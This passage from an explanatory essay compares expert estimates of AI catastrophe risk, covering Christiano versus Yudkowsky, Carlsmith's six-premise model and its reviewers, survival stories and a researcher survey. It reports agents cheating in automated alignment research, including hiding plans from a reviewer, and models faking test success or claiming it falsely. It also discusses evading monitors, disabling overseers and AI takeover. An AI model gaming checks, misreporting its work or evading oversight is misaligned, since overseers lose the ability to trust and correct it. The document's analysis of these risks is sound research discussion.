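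The reviewer thought the second case more plausible. A company can specify what it wants from more capable AI, such as a higher score, and train AI systems to do the research needed to achieve it. Specifying success in alignment may be much harder. The reviewer also suspected that an AI designed specifically to improve itself could suddenly overtake more ordinary AIs. In a simple model of such growth, ability x increases at a rate of kx², where k is a constant, and becomes infinite after time 1/(kx), where x is the current ability. If a new design made k ten times as large, 24 remaining months would shrink to 2.4, leaving AI much less time to help with alignment.

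Chen and colleagues also compared their agents with people. They recruited 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and gave each of them up to eight hours to develop an idea. The 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues do not regard this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

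In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet's winning solution used only about 2,400 examples, but the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment.

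This is strong evidence for Christiano's narrower claim that AI can do useful alignment research before it can kill everyone, but much weaker evidence that such research will be finished in time. The agents worked on failures that people had already identified and could easily measure. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may show up only when an AI works on a task for days, which would make each experiment slow. If so, they expect alignment to improve more slowly than general ability.

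Christiano's doubts in 2026 also show that his 2022 prediction guarantees little. He estimates that the pace of AI progress has roughly doubled, the point at which he expected AI to be a great help with alignment, but he still does not expect any single current approach to work.

### A planner and its supervisor

Christiano and Alfour spent much of their discussion on a simplified plan for using AI to supervise AI. A Planning AI proposes actions. People judge a random sample of its proposals with the help of a Supervisor AI, and training rewards the planner according to their judgements. Training should favour a planner that tries to make good proposals, provided the planner reliably gets a low reward for any proposal it knows people would dislike. Christiano saw two main ways this could fail. The judgements might not be good enough, or the planner might behave well only until it could safely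 stop doing so.

Alfour described a case in which the judgements fail. At first, people and the supervisor can judge plans whose effects appear within a day, and the planner learns to avoid bad plans of that kind. The planner then becomes able to plan years ahead and recommends a plan that will do harm much later. The supervisor misses the danger, and people approve the plan.

Christiano asked how the planner could have learned to plan years ahead when nobody had waited years to see the results of its earlier plans. It might have improved its reasoning, for example, or learned a method on short plans that also works on long ones. Whatever the explanation, he thought the supervisor could benefit in the same way. In his version, the planner and the supervisor are parts of one network and receive the same data. Training rewards the planner for good plans and the supervisor for accurate answers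 about them. If the planner uses a calculator, the supervisor sees the result too.

Alfour then argued that the danger might come from outside the network, because an AI that takes notes, uses tools and interacts with other systems can do some of its thinking where researchers who examine the network's numbers would not find it. Christiano agreed that, in principle, even an AI with pencil and paper could think in ways that the network alone could not. Such a combination could deliberately take power from humanity without the network representing that aim. But he thought Alfour was moving the difficulty from one system to the next. A competent supervisor should count the creation of a larger system that nobody controls among a plan's bad consequences.

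They did not settle whether a supervisor would be that competent. Christiano's own research was about cases where the planner implicitly understands something that the supervisor does not use in its answers. As far as the LessWrong reviewer knew a year later, this research had not produced a complete solution.

They also disagreed about how much investment alignment would receive and how companies would respond to bad results. Christiano predicted that 5–50% of investment in AI would go to alignment, and Alfour 1–5%. Christiano expected experiments to show an AI behaving well until it could disable its overseer, and he thought these results would persuade the leading companies to slow down. He expected a delay of one to two years in a typical bad case. Alfour doubted that laboratory results would convince anyone, and he did not expect an AI to try anything similar in the real world before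 it could succeed.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

Yudkowsky had argued that people cannot judge an AI's plan if its consequences are too complicated for them to work out. Christiano called that probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He thinks that in almost every field of research and development, people can recognise a good solution far more easily than they can produce one. Similarly, finding the factors of 8,051 by dividing it by each prime number in turn takes 23 divisions, while checking that 83 × 97 gives 8,051 takes one multiplication.

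The LessWrong reviewer agreed with Christiano on the general point and criticized Yudkowsky for not acknowledging it. But the reviewer still saw major obstacles to making any checking-based safety method foolproof.

Four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, including Geoffrey Irving, set out the obstacles in more detail in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). They accept that people can check a mathematical proof or a piece of code fairly reliably, but worry about tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Most nineteenth-century physicists, for example, believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until new experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity changed their minds. Science usually recovers from such mistakes because somebody eventually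 tests the idea. But if researchers wrongly conclude that an AI is aligned, a company may deploy it before anyone discovers the error.

Bowkis and colleagues think this could happen even if no AI tries to sabotage the research. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. If one in ten of an AI's proposals were sound, and reviewers accepted 90% of the sound ones and 5% of the flawed ones, two thirds of the accepted proposals would be sound. If the AI then learned to make flawed proposals that reviewers accepted half the time, that share would fall to 17%. Christiano may be right that reviewing a proposal takes far less work than writing one, but people could still end up trusting bad research.

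Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how people combine many separate findings. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of secretly scheming to pursue its own aims. Researchers give it ten tests, each of which an honest AI always passes and a scheming one passes half the time. If the AI passes all ten and the tests are independent, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten tests share a flaw that lets every scheming AI through, the chance falls only to about 9%. Researchers who overlooked that possibility would underestimate the risk about ninetyfold, even if they carried out each test perfectly.

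One possible remedy is to split a hard judgement into easier ones. In debate, a method that Irving helped to propose in 2018, two AI systems argue about a claim until a person has to judge only one crucial step. Bowkis and colleagues reply that some steps will still be matters of judgement, and that existing methods do not deal well with probabilities that depend on one another. The LessWrong reviewer similarly objected that a person can check one line of a formal proof without understanding the rest, but may have to learn a whole new way of thinking to follow an unfamiliar informal argument, and cannot learn it from a fragment.

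Recent models often submit work that looks better than it is. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports that, on coding tasks that are impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. These are extreme conditions, and the researchers say that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch, which for now supports Christiano's claim about checking. But they add that this behaviour seems to get worse as tasks get harder, as Yudkowsky would expect.

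Chen and colleagues used an AI monitor to search all 1,601 of their agents' attempts, including the written reasoning, and found cheating in 39. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten it built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer (some attempts did more than one of these). In one of the eight, the agent wrote that it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern". Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission, ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted.

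The monitor could catch these agents partly because they wrote down what they were doing. Any agent that hid its cheating completely would have counted as honest, so 39 is a minimum. Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

They did not test what happens when developers penalise cheating. As Christiano and Wiblin noted, penalties sometimes teach a model to cheat more cleverly, because they apply only to cheating that somebody detects. For example, a model might cheat 100 times and a monitor might catch 80 of those cases. If training turns 40 of the 80 into honest work and the other 40 into cheating that the monitor misses, the monitor will record no cheating, but 60 cases will remain.

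Yudkowsky had predicted something similar about training an AI against a detector of hostile thoughts, so findings of this kind support his view. They matter more than the 39 cases because Christiano's hope of learning from failures depends on corrections that remove the fault. But the evidence is only moderate, because "sometimes" leaves open how often it happens and better monitoring might make honest work the easier option.

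### Whether evolution is a good guide to training

Christiano considers animal breeding a better comparison for AI training than natural selection, because breeders decide which traits they want and can adjust their methods. He thinks humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely have those traits across the whole present range of human behaviour. He also thinks that if the smartest of these friendly humans carefully continued the programme, it might not break down until people's abilities were far beyond those of current humans.

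The LessWrong reviewer was less confident. People in a breeding programme might learn to game whatever test the breeders used. Breeders could also select from humans who are already friendly, whereas nobody has an aligned superhuman AI to start with. A commenter who agreed with almost all of Christiano's other points was also quite unsure how the programme would turn out.

Quintin Pope is considerably more optimistic than Christiano. In 2023 he put his P(doom) at around 5%, compared with Soares's 95%. He thinks people acquire their values through a fairly simple process that is not very different from how neural networks learn.

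In their 2023 essay, Nora Belrose and Pope argue that evolution influenced this process only indirectly. Evolution selected genes, the genes built a brain, and the brain learned what to value from its experiences. Gradient descent, the standard procedure for training AI, adjusts the network's numbers directly, and developers choose the examples and the scoring. Belrose and Pope therefore expect gradient descent to shape an AI's values more reliably than evolution shaped ours.

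A common example in this dispute is ice cream, which Yudkowsky cites as something people want although evolution never selected anyone for wanting it. Pope answers that eating ice cream activates the brain's reward circuits, so people who eat it learn to want more. On this account the learning worked as it should, and developers should avoid rewarding behaviour they don't want. Pope admits that this is not easy, because developers often train an AI with a learned reward function and don't know exactly what it rewards.

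One critic replied that this admission concedes most of what Yudkowsky's argument requires. To avoid the problem, an AI would have to notice that it was being rewarded for something bad and refuse to learn from it. The critic asked who had built such a system and how they had trained it. Pope's position doesn't strictly require such a system, since developers could correct the reward themselves, but they would first have to notice the mistake.

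The automated research gives Belrose and Pope some support. Chen and colleagues report that 74% of the methods used the target model's own answers as training material, so the improvement did not depend on imitating a stronger model. Small amounts of training changed behaviour in situations the agents had not prepared for. But the audits measured what the models did, and different goals could produce the same good behaviour, as with Yudkowsky's red barn.

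The cheating on impossible coding tasks resembles the ice cream case. A model rewarded for passing tests may learn to pass them by any available means. Pope can blame the reward, while Yudkowsky can answer that developers will always reward something they did not intend. Companies know about this kind of cheating and have good commercial reasons to eliminate it, yet it persists. This slightly supports Yudkowsky's view that rewards are hard to specify, but it does not show that more capable systems will develop goals that are fatal to people.

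### Whether Yudkowsky's experience justifies his confidence

Yudkowsky's confidence rests partly on how little progress he and his colleagues made on alignment in about twenty years. Christiano replies that society has spent very little effort on the problem. He thinks MIRI would also fail at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve, so he considers its failure to find a formula for corrigibility weak evidence that corrigibility is unworkable.

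Bayes' rule shows why the size of the effort matters. If the odds that the problem has a solution start out even, and a small group would find an existing solution 10% of the time, the group's failure raises the chance that no solution exists only from 50% to 53%. The failure of a large field with a 90% chance of finding an existing solution would raise it to 91%. Yudkowsky could reasonably say that MIRI's chance was better than 10%, but it would have to be much better to support near-certainty.

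Christiano also thinks Yudkowsky judges future AI systems and future researchers by different standards. Yudkowsky readily assumes that an AI will find some way to cause trouble, even if nobody can say which. But when he assesses a research programme, he often attacks one way of carrying it out and gives researchers little credit for the better versions they may find. Christiano accepts that a mathematician can have good intuitions about a theorem without having proved it, but if two mathematicians with similar experience disagree, they have to go back to the proof. He thinks Yudkowsky should likewise support his intuitions with more careful arguments or with successful predictions.

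He mentions two of Yudkowsky's predictions that went badly. One was that physicists were wrong about the Higgs boson, which they discovered in 2012, and the other was that a small group was more likely than a large industry to build real AI. The LessWrong reviewer, who is sympathetic to Yudkowsky, called the first incredibly biased. The second looks worse now than in 2022, since very large companies are building the leading systems. Neither prediction is about alignment, so they weaken the case for trusting Yudkowsky's judgement in general more than they weaken any particular argument.

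The reviewer thought that people on Christiano's side are often overconfident too, though Christiano less than most, and mainly complained that Christiano did not sound alarmed enough. The reviewer compared AI development to a company that plans to set off a supernova near the solar system and promises to direct the explosion away from Earth, even though it doesn't understand the theory. Nobody would need to prove that the redirection would fail before asking the company to stop. The comparison supports caution, and Christiano has since called for a pause himself, but it does not support putting the probability of catastrophe close to 100%.

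The comparison with human researchers is somewhat relevant to Christiano's point about effort. On three of the seven failures, none of the human ideas improved every benchmark without significantly harming the model's other abilities, but within hours the automated agents found methods that did. A few dozen people working for a day can evidently miss solutions that exist. This is only weak evidence about corrigibility in a superintelligence, because nobody can run 150 scored attempts at that problem.

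Another review comment, under a copy of *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, says that where Yudkowsky and Christiano differ, most people working on alignment were closer to Christiano and mostly still are. Many of them had read the same arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions. One commenter, however, had privately listed his own disagreements with *AGI Ruin* before he saw Christiano's, and found 11 points in common.

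Someone, evidently Yudkowsky, replied by asking Christiano why he had kept the list private, and suggested that people might have been afraid to disagree openly until Christiano did. If that is right, outsiders who followed the debate before June 2022 would have overestimated how many researchers shared Yudkowsky's view.

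## Carlsmith's step-by-step calculation and its reviewers

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about so many things that it is hard to tell which disagreements most affect their estimates. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith tried to make the sources of such differences easier to find. Carlsmith was then a philosopher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. He split one route to catastrophe into six premises, gave each a probability and multiplied the probabilities.

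In this scenario, AI systems with the wrong goals take power from people. Carlsmith left out other dangers, such as people using AI as a weapon. He chose 2070 as the deadline because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether the premises came true.

### The six premises

The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They also make plans and carry them out, and they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from having power over it. Each probability below assumes that all the premises above it are true.

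| Premise | Claim | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | By 2070, people can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | People have strong reasons to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that sometimes do but still look worth using | 40% | 20.8% |
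| High-impact failures | Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | This permanently removes nearly all of humanity from power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and called it highly unstable. In a footnote he gave a low estimate of about 0.1% and a high estimate of about 40%. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that do not fit all six premises.

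By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10%. Shorter timelines alone cannot explain the increase, because even if he had become certain of Timelines and Incentives, his original figures for the other four premises would give only 9.9%. He must also have become more worried about what happens once people can build such systems, or about routes outside the six premises. He had told Soares, who reviewed the report, that he was thinking of revising Disempowerment, because a world in which AI does a trillion dollars of damage may well be one that loses control completely. Raising that premise from 40% to 80% would double the total to 10.3%.

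### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy asked others to review the report and give their own probabilities. Carlsmith published twelve of the reviews in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The table lists them from the highest overall estimate to the lowest, with the product of each reviewer's probabilities for the individual steps for comparison.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Overall estimate |
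|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | 69% | over 77% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
| *Carlsmith* | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% | 5% |
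| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% | 2% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99% | 50% | none given | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | – | below 0.001% |
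| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

The reviewers are not a random sample of experts, so their average means little. But eight of their twelve overall estimates fall within Carlsmith's own range of 0.1% to 40%, so much of the disagreement between them is no larger than his own uncertainty.

The table shows which premises separate the more worried reviewers from the less worried. It leaves out Soares, who gave his six figures off the cuff, and Thorstad, two of whose figures are so small that they would dominate the averages. Of the remaining reviewers, eight gave a usable figure for every premise. The table compares the four with the highest products (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Levinstein and Nanda) with the other four (Tarsney, the software engineer, Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel). It uses geometric means because the figures are multiplied together.

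| Premise | More worried four | Less worried four | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 70% | 44% | 1.6 |
| Incentives | 72% | 71% | 1.0 |
| Alignment difficulty | 71% | 39% | 1.8 |
| High-impact failures | 80% | 34% | 2.4 |
| Disempowerment | 70% | 41% | 1.7 |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 68% | 1.4 |
| All six | 19% | 1.1% | 17 |

No single premise explains the 17-fold gap. Alignment difficulty, High-impact failures and Disempowerment together account for a factor of about 7, and Incentives for almost none of it. The ratio for High-impact failures is large because of the software engineer's 10% estimate, and falls to 1.6 without it. Because the calculation multiplies the premises' probabilities, reviewers who differ by only a factor of two on each of several premises can end up more than ten times apart, even if neither holds an extreme view on any premise.

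The total from Thorstad, a philosopher, is about 230,000 times smaller than Carlsmith's, mostly because of two premises. He put Alignment difficulty at 0.1% and Disempowerment at 0.5%, while Carlsmith put each at 40%. With Carlsmith's figures for those two, Thorstad's total would be 0.7%, close to Aschenbrenner's. Thorstad wanted a better argument for instrumental convergence, and he doubted that humanity could lose power permanently. One commenter laughed at his total. Another replied that there is nothing wrong in principle with a very low probability, but also found some of the reviewers' numbers ridiculous.

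A low total doesn't always mean that a reviewer considered AI safe. Wallace, a philosopher of physics, arrived at 2% mainly because he saw only a 10% chance that APS systems would be possible by 2070. His other figures imply a 17% chance that such systems, if possible by then, would permanently disempower humanity, compared with 8% for Carlsmith's figures. With Carlsmith's 65% for Timelines, Wallace's total would have been 11%, more than twice Carlsmith's. Progress since 2021 has made very low figures for Timelines hard to defend, so some of the totals in the lower half of the table are less reassuring now.

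### Whether people would correct the failures

Aschenbrenner accepted Carlsmith's figures for Incentives, Alignment difficulty and High-impact failures. In *Alignment report reviewer questions* (Aschenbrenner, 2021), he says he mainly disagrees about whether people can stop AI systems that have started to do damage, and about how bad it would be if they couldn't. He lowered Disempowerment from 40% to 20% and Catastrophe from 95% to 50%, which together reduce the total by a factor of 3.8. His longer timelines reduce it by a further factor of 2.6, more than either of the other changes alone, although he argued about timelines least. With Carlsmith's timelines, his estimate would be about 1.3%.

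He expected correction to work because other agents would keep a misaligned AI in check, as misaligned agents already do with one another. His examples were Amazon, which has a lot of power and doesn't share all of society's aims, and China, which has a huge military. A rogue AI would face rival AI systems, many of them built to defend against it. It would also need computer chips, and he suggested that the US Navy could intercept chip shipments and missiles could destroy the data centres. He thought AI could win only if a system improved too suddenly for anyone to react, or if many different systems deceived everyone for years and were put in charge of all the world's armies before they revealed themselves.

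Carlsmith replied that competition among powerful agents does not protect anyone too weak to take part. Humans hold one another in check, and none has taken over the world, but chimpanzees still have no say in what happens to them. He imagined many powerful AI systems, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website. None can defeat the others, and people can no longer compete with any of them.

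He also saw an obvious reason many systems might be misaligned at the same time. If nobody knows how to align an APS system, every company and government will be building misaligned ones. People could order one misaligned system to fight another, but they would have to give it more resources to make it win. Training uses far more computing power than running a finished system, so a rogue AI might need only a small share of the world's chips, which it could buy, steal or hide.

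Aschenbrenner's point about competition is a good reason to expect people to survive the first failures. It's a weaker reason to expect them to stay in control for decades, because it depends on their own tools keeping up with the systems they have to restrain. Carlsmith considered relying on such tools a temporary fix unless somebody solves alignment.

On Catastrophe, Aschenbrenner argued that people would fight hard against an AI whose goals were obviously terrible, so any AI they allowed to take over would probably be only slightly misaligned. For example, it might maximise economic output and neglect opera. He compared a takeover by such an AI to losing an election to a party one dislikes, and thought an AI's values might even turn out better than ours. Carlsmith answered that in most of these scenarios people would have wanted to stop the takeover but been unable to. He expected that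 if a powerful system pursued its goals far enough, little of what people care about would remain, even if those goals were merely unrelated to human welfare.

A reviewer can easily apply the same doubt to two premises, and Aschenbrenner may have done so. He wrote that his 20% for Disempowerment mostly covered takeovers that would be catastrophic, which already excludes the mild ones. If it excludes them completely, his figure for Catastrophe should be close to 100%, and his total would be 1% instead of 0.5%. He also hoped that an AI might have better values, which is a separate reason for a lower Catastrophe figure.

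Soares, by contrast, thought Carlsmith was too optimistic about correction. He thought few AI systems would be capable of doing a trillion dollars of damage but incapable of killing everyone, so the world would probably get no warning. If it did get one, he expected governments to waste it. He and Aschenbrenner both used the COVID pandemic as evidence. Aschenbrenner pointed out that regulators had suspended a vaccine over extremely rare side effects, which suggests that society is too cautious about new technology. Soares predicted that even a pandemic costing $10 trillion would not lead governments to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them.

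Both observations can be true, because regulators are much stricter about products that need approval than about research. Companies mostly train new AI models without asking permission, so Soares's comparison is the closer one. Carlsmith found it fairly compelling. But he thought that if an AI killed 50 million people before somebody stopped it, the reaction would be far stronger, with research bans and perhaps threats to bomb large computing centres. He noted that the much smaller accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had caused strong public opposition to nuclear power.

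### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares's second objection was to the method. He argued that people who try to seem reasonably unsure of every step will give each one something like 50%, so the result will depend mostly on the number of steps. At 50% each, six steps give 1.6% and three steps give 12.5%. Carlsmith had included a three-step version in an appendix, and Soares noticed that Carlsmith's 5% was close to the geometric mean of those two figures.

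Yudkowsky calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy. In the standard example, from 2015, the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him a 50% chance of surviving each one, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who survives the first three stages is probably a strong campaigner, so his chance of surviving the fourth should be well above 50%.

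The method can go wrong in at least three ways. People may forget that each probability assumes all the earlier steps have happened. They may avoid figures like 97% even when those are correct. And the outcome may happen even if one of the steps doesn't. A commenter under *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* adds that anyone can lower an estimate by adding conditions. If a modest person gives 99% to each of ten conditions that are practically certain, the total falls by about a tenth.

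Carlsmith accepted that this was a danger but did not think people should stop dividing arguments into steps, because some predictions do require several separate things to happen. He gave the example of a person who wins the lottery and soon afterwards is struck by lightning while a shark is eating him. People who estimate the chance of such an event as a whole may not notice how much it requires. He thought the skill was to find how many steps an argument really has, and that the argument for AI catastrophe has at least three: powerful AI arrives, alignment is a hard problem, and people fail to deal with it. He thought reasonable people could be unsure of each for largely unrelated reasons.

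Carlsmith also denied that his premises miss most of the danger. Almost any story of AI takeover includes high-impact failures and disempowerment, so he thought the main omissions were scenarios with weak incentives or easy alignment, and he did not think these made up more than half of the risk. A forecaster who commented on the report defended the method from experience, saying that people tend to overestimate the chance that an event such as a border clash will lead to something dramatic such as a war, and that working through the intermediate steps usually corrects this.

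In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put Carlsmith's premises to 21 superforecasters and asked them whether the product of their probabilities differed from the probability they would have given directly. Three of the earlier reviewers had made that comparison, and for all three the product was lower. Kokotajlo's figures multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%, partly to correct for the multiple-stage fallacy. Garfinkel's product was 0.4%, which surprised him because he would have guessed a couple of percent. Soares got 77% from three steps and 69% from six.

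In odds, the difference is a factor of about 1.5 for Soares, 2.4 for Kokotajlo and 5 for Garfinkel. Three people is a small sample, but their agreement suggests that Soares was right about the direction of the bias. However, the method doesn't explain most of the disagreement between Garfinkel and Kokotajlo, whose products differ by a factor of more than 100 even though both used the same six steps.

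Carlsmith had also tried rewording his premises so that they described things going well. Soares objected that this changed nothing, because survival still needed only one premise to be true, while catastrophe needed all of them to fail. He proposed testing for the bias with an argument in which survival has several requirements. If humanity needs three things to survive, and someone who wants to sound moderate gives them probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is only 22.5%. Carlsmith replied that such an argument depends on whether humanity really needs all three, since it might survive even if one were missing.

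### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, a paper in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, start from survival instead of catastrophe. They describe four "survival stories":

- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles prevent anyone from building extremely powerful AI.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
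- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

One success is enough, so AI destroys humanity only if all four fail. Christiano's saving throws worked in much the same way. Write F₁ to F₄ for the failures of the four stories, in the order listed. Then

P(doom) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × P(F₃ | F₁, F₂) × P(F₄ | F₁, F₂, F₃)

"Doom" here includes extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It excludes AI systems governing people who are otherwise free to live as they like.

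Cappelen and colleagues find a serious difficulty with each story. Companies are putting a lot of talent and money into AI, and systems that improve themselves could overcome obstacles that stop human researchers. Even without superintelligence, millions of human-level systems running the economy and weapons might be able to destroy humanity. A ban would need every country to agree, although each would gain by breaking it. Powerful AI systems would compete with people for resources and might resist attempts to control them. Oversight would have to become more reliable as the systems became more powerful.

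The difficulties arise partly because the paper covers a few thousand years. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing each year, it would probably last until 2070, but it would have an 86% chance of failing within 2,000 years. The longer period makes the paper's estimates hard to compare with Carlsmith's.

Cappelen and colleagues calculate P(doom) for several imaginary people. A pessimist who gives each of the four stories a 10% chance of success, assuming the previous ones have failed, gets 66%. A strong optimist who gives each story 90% gets 0.01%. Someone who gives each an even chance gets 6.25%. Someone who considers alignment the best hope, and gives the stories 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%, gets 21.6%. The pessimist's chance of doom is 6,561 times the optimist's, although their chances of survival differ by less than a factor of three.

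The paper concludes that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". Suppose there is an 80% chance that one of the two plateaus saves humanity. Alignment and oversight together would then need at least a 75% chance of success in the remaining cases to keep the total risk below 5%. Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist's confidence is unjustified given the difficulties they describe.

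They also say that starting from survival shifts the burden of proof to people who consider the risk small. For example, a cautious person who gives any speculative claim about the future a probability of 30% would get a 0.07% chance of catastrophe from Carlsmith's six premises. If asked instead about the four survival stories, she would give each a 70% chance of failing and get 24%. The two calculations describe somewhat different events, but her answers differ more than three-hundredfold because she is sceptical of whatever she is asked to consider.

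Soares's objection still applies to the survival stories, because the probability of doom is still a product of several probabilities. With an even chance at each step, it comes to 1 in 16, which is higher than 1 in 64 only because there are four steps instead of six. Lifland made a related objection to Carlsmith's report. He wanted forecasters to ask how humanity might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, as well as how it might avoid each disaster along the way.

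The result also depends on whether the stories tend to fail together. In the table below, all four stories have the same chance of success. In the middle column, that chance depends on how well governments and companies cooperate. They are equally likely to cooperate well, which adds 20 percentage points to every story's chance, or badly, which subtracts 20.

| Average chance that each story succeeds | P(doom) if the stories are independent | P(doom) if all depend on cooperation | P(doom) if all succeed or fail together |
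|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.8% | 3.1% | 30% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 12.4% | 50% |
| 30% | 24% | 36% | 70% |

Nobody in the table is close to certain about any single story, yet the totals range from under 1% to 70%. Correlation has the largest effect on the optimist's estimate, which rises almost fortyfold from the first column to the last, while the pessimist's only triples. Yudkowsky's expectations are closest to the last column.

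The formula allows for correlation, provided that people imagine the earlier stories failing before they judge the next one. In the middle row, the first story has a 50% chance of success. If it fails, cooperation is probably poor, so the second has a 42% chance. The third has a 36% chance if the first two fail, and the fourth has a 33% chance if the first three fail. This gives a 12.4% chance that all four fail, while someone who wrote down 50% each time would get 6.3%.

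Failure in one place can also make success elsewhere more likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city. Since nothing terrible has happened, nobody restricts the research, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the safety system and destroys humanity. Had the first AI destroyed the city, governments might have banned such research in time. If each of the last three stories had a 70% chance of success, instead of 50%, once the earlier ones had failed, the 6.3% would fall to 1.4%.

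Cappelen and colleagues suggest that safety researchers prepare to use any accident or near-accident to win support for a ban, and that the public hold the whole industry responsible instead of one careless company. They do not conclude that people should let accidents happen. Their suggestions would help only if governments responded to warnings, which Soares doubts and Aschenbrenner expects.

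## A survey of researchers and a structured debate

Open Philanthropy chose Carlsmith's reviewers, so their figures don't measure how common each opinion is among researchers. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI tried to find out by sending two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI. *Existential risk from AI survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports 44 replies, a response rate of 38%.

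### What researchers told Bensinger

Bensinger wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Contacts at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI passed the questions on to their colleagues. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, first as a result of humanity not doing enough technical safety research, and then as a result of AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

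The median answers were 20% and 30%, and the means were about 30% and 40%. Individual answers ranged from about 1% to about 99%. Bensinger also compared answers to the second question by employer.

| Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 80% | 70% |
| No employer given | 45% | 35% |
| All other named organisations | 28% | 26% |
| OpenAI only | 21% | 26% |

The replies were anonymous, but Yudkowsky's view would clearly be near the top of the range, where one person answered 98% and 96%. He was far more pessimistic than almost all the respondents, and even MIRI's mean of 80% is well below Soares's 95%. Christiano, long cited as the optimist among worried researchers, was only somewhat more hopeful than a typical respondent. His estimate that year was an expected loss of 10–20% of the future's value, which is below the median of 30% and close to the OpenAI mean.

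The difference between employers is also much smaller than the difference between Soares and Christiano. Measured in odds, MIRI's median is about 6.6 times the median for the other named organisations, while Soares's 95% is 67 times Christiano's 2023 estimate of AI takeover.

### Who replied, and what they thought he meant

Because 73 of the 117 people surveyed did not reply, the survey is weak evidence of what the whole group thought. About 22 respondents answered 30% or more to the second question. If everyone who didn't reply would have given a lower figure, about 19% of the 117 were that worried. If they would all have given at least 30%, the share was about 81%. The true share is probably well inside that range, but nobody knows where.

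Bensinger suspected that his involvement had affected the answers. He worked at MIRI and had been arguing on a forum that the risk was high. People who followed the discussion may have been more likely to reply, or may have shifted their answers towards his. MIRI's staff do not seem to have been much more likely to reply than others, since they made up 15% of the people he asked and 19% of the respondents who named an employer. Without the five MIRI respondents, the mean for the second question would fall from 40% to about 35%.

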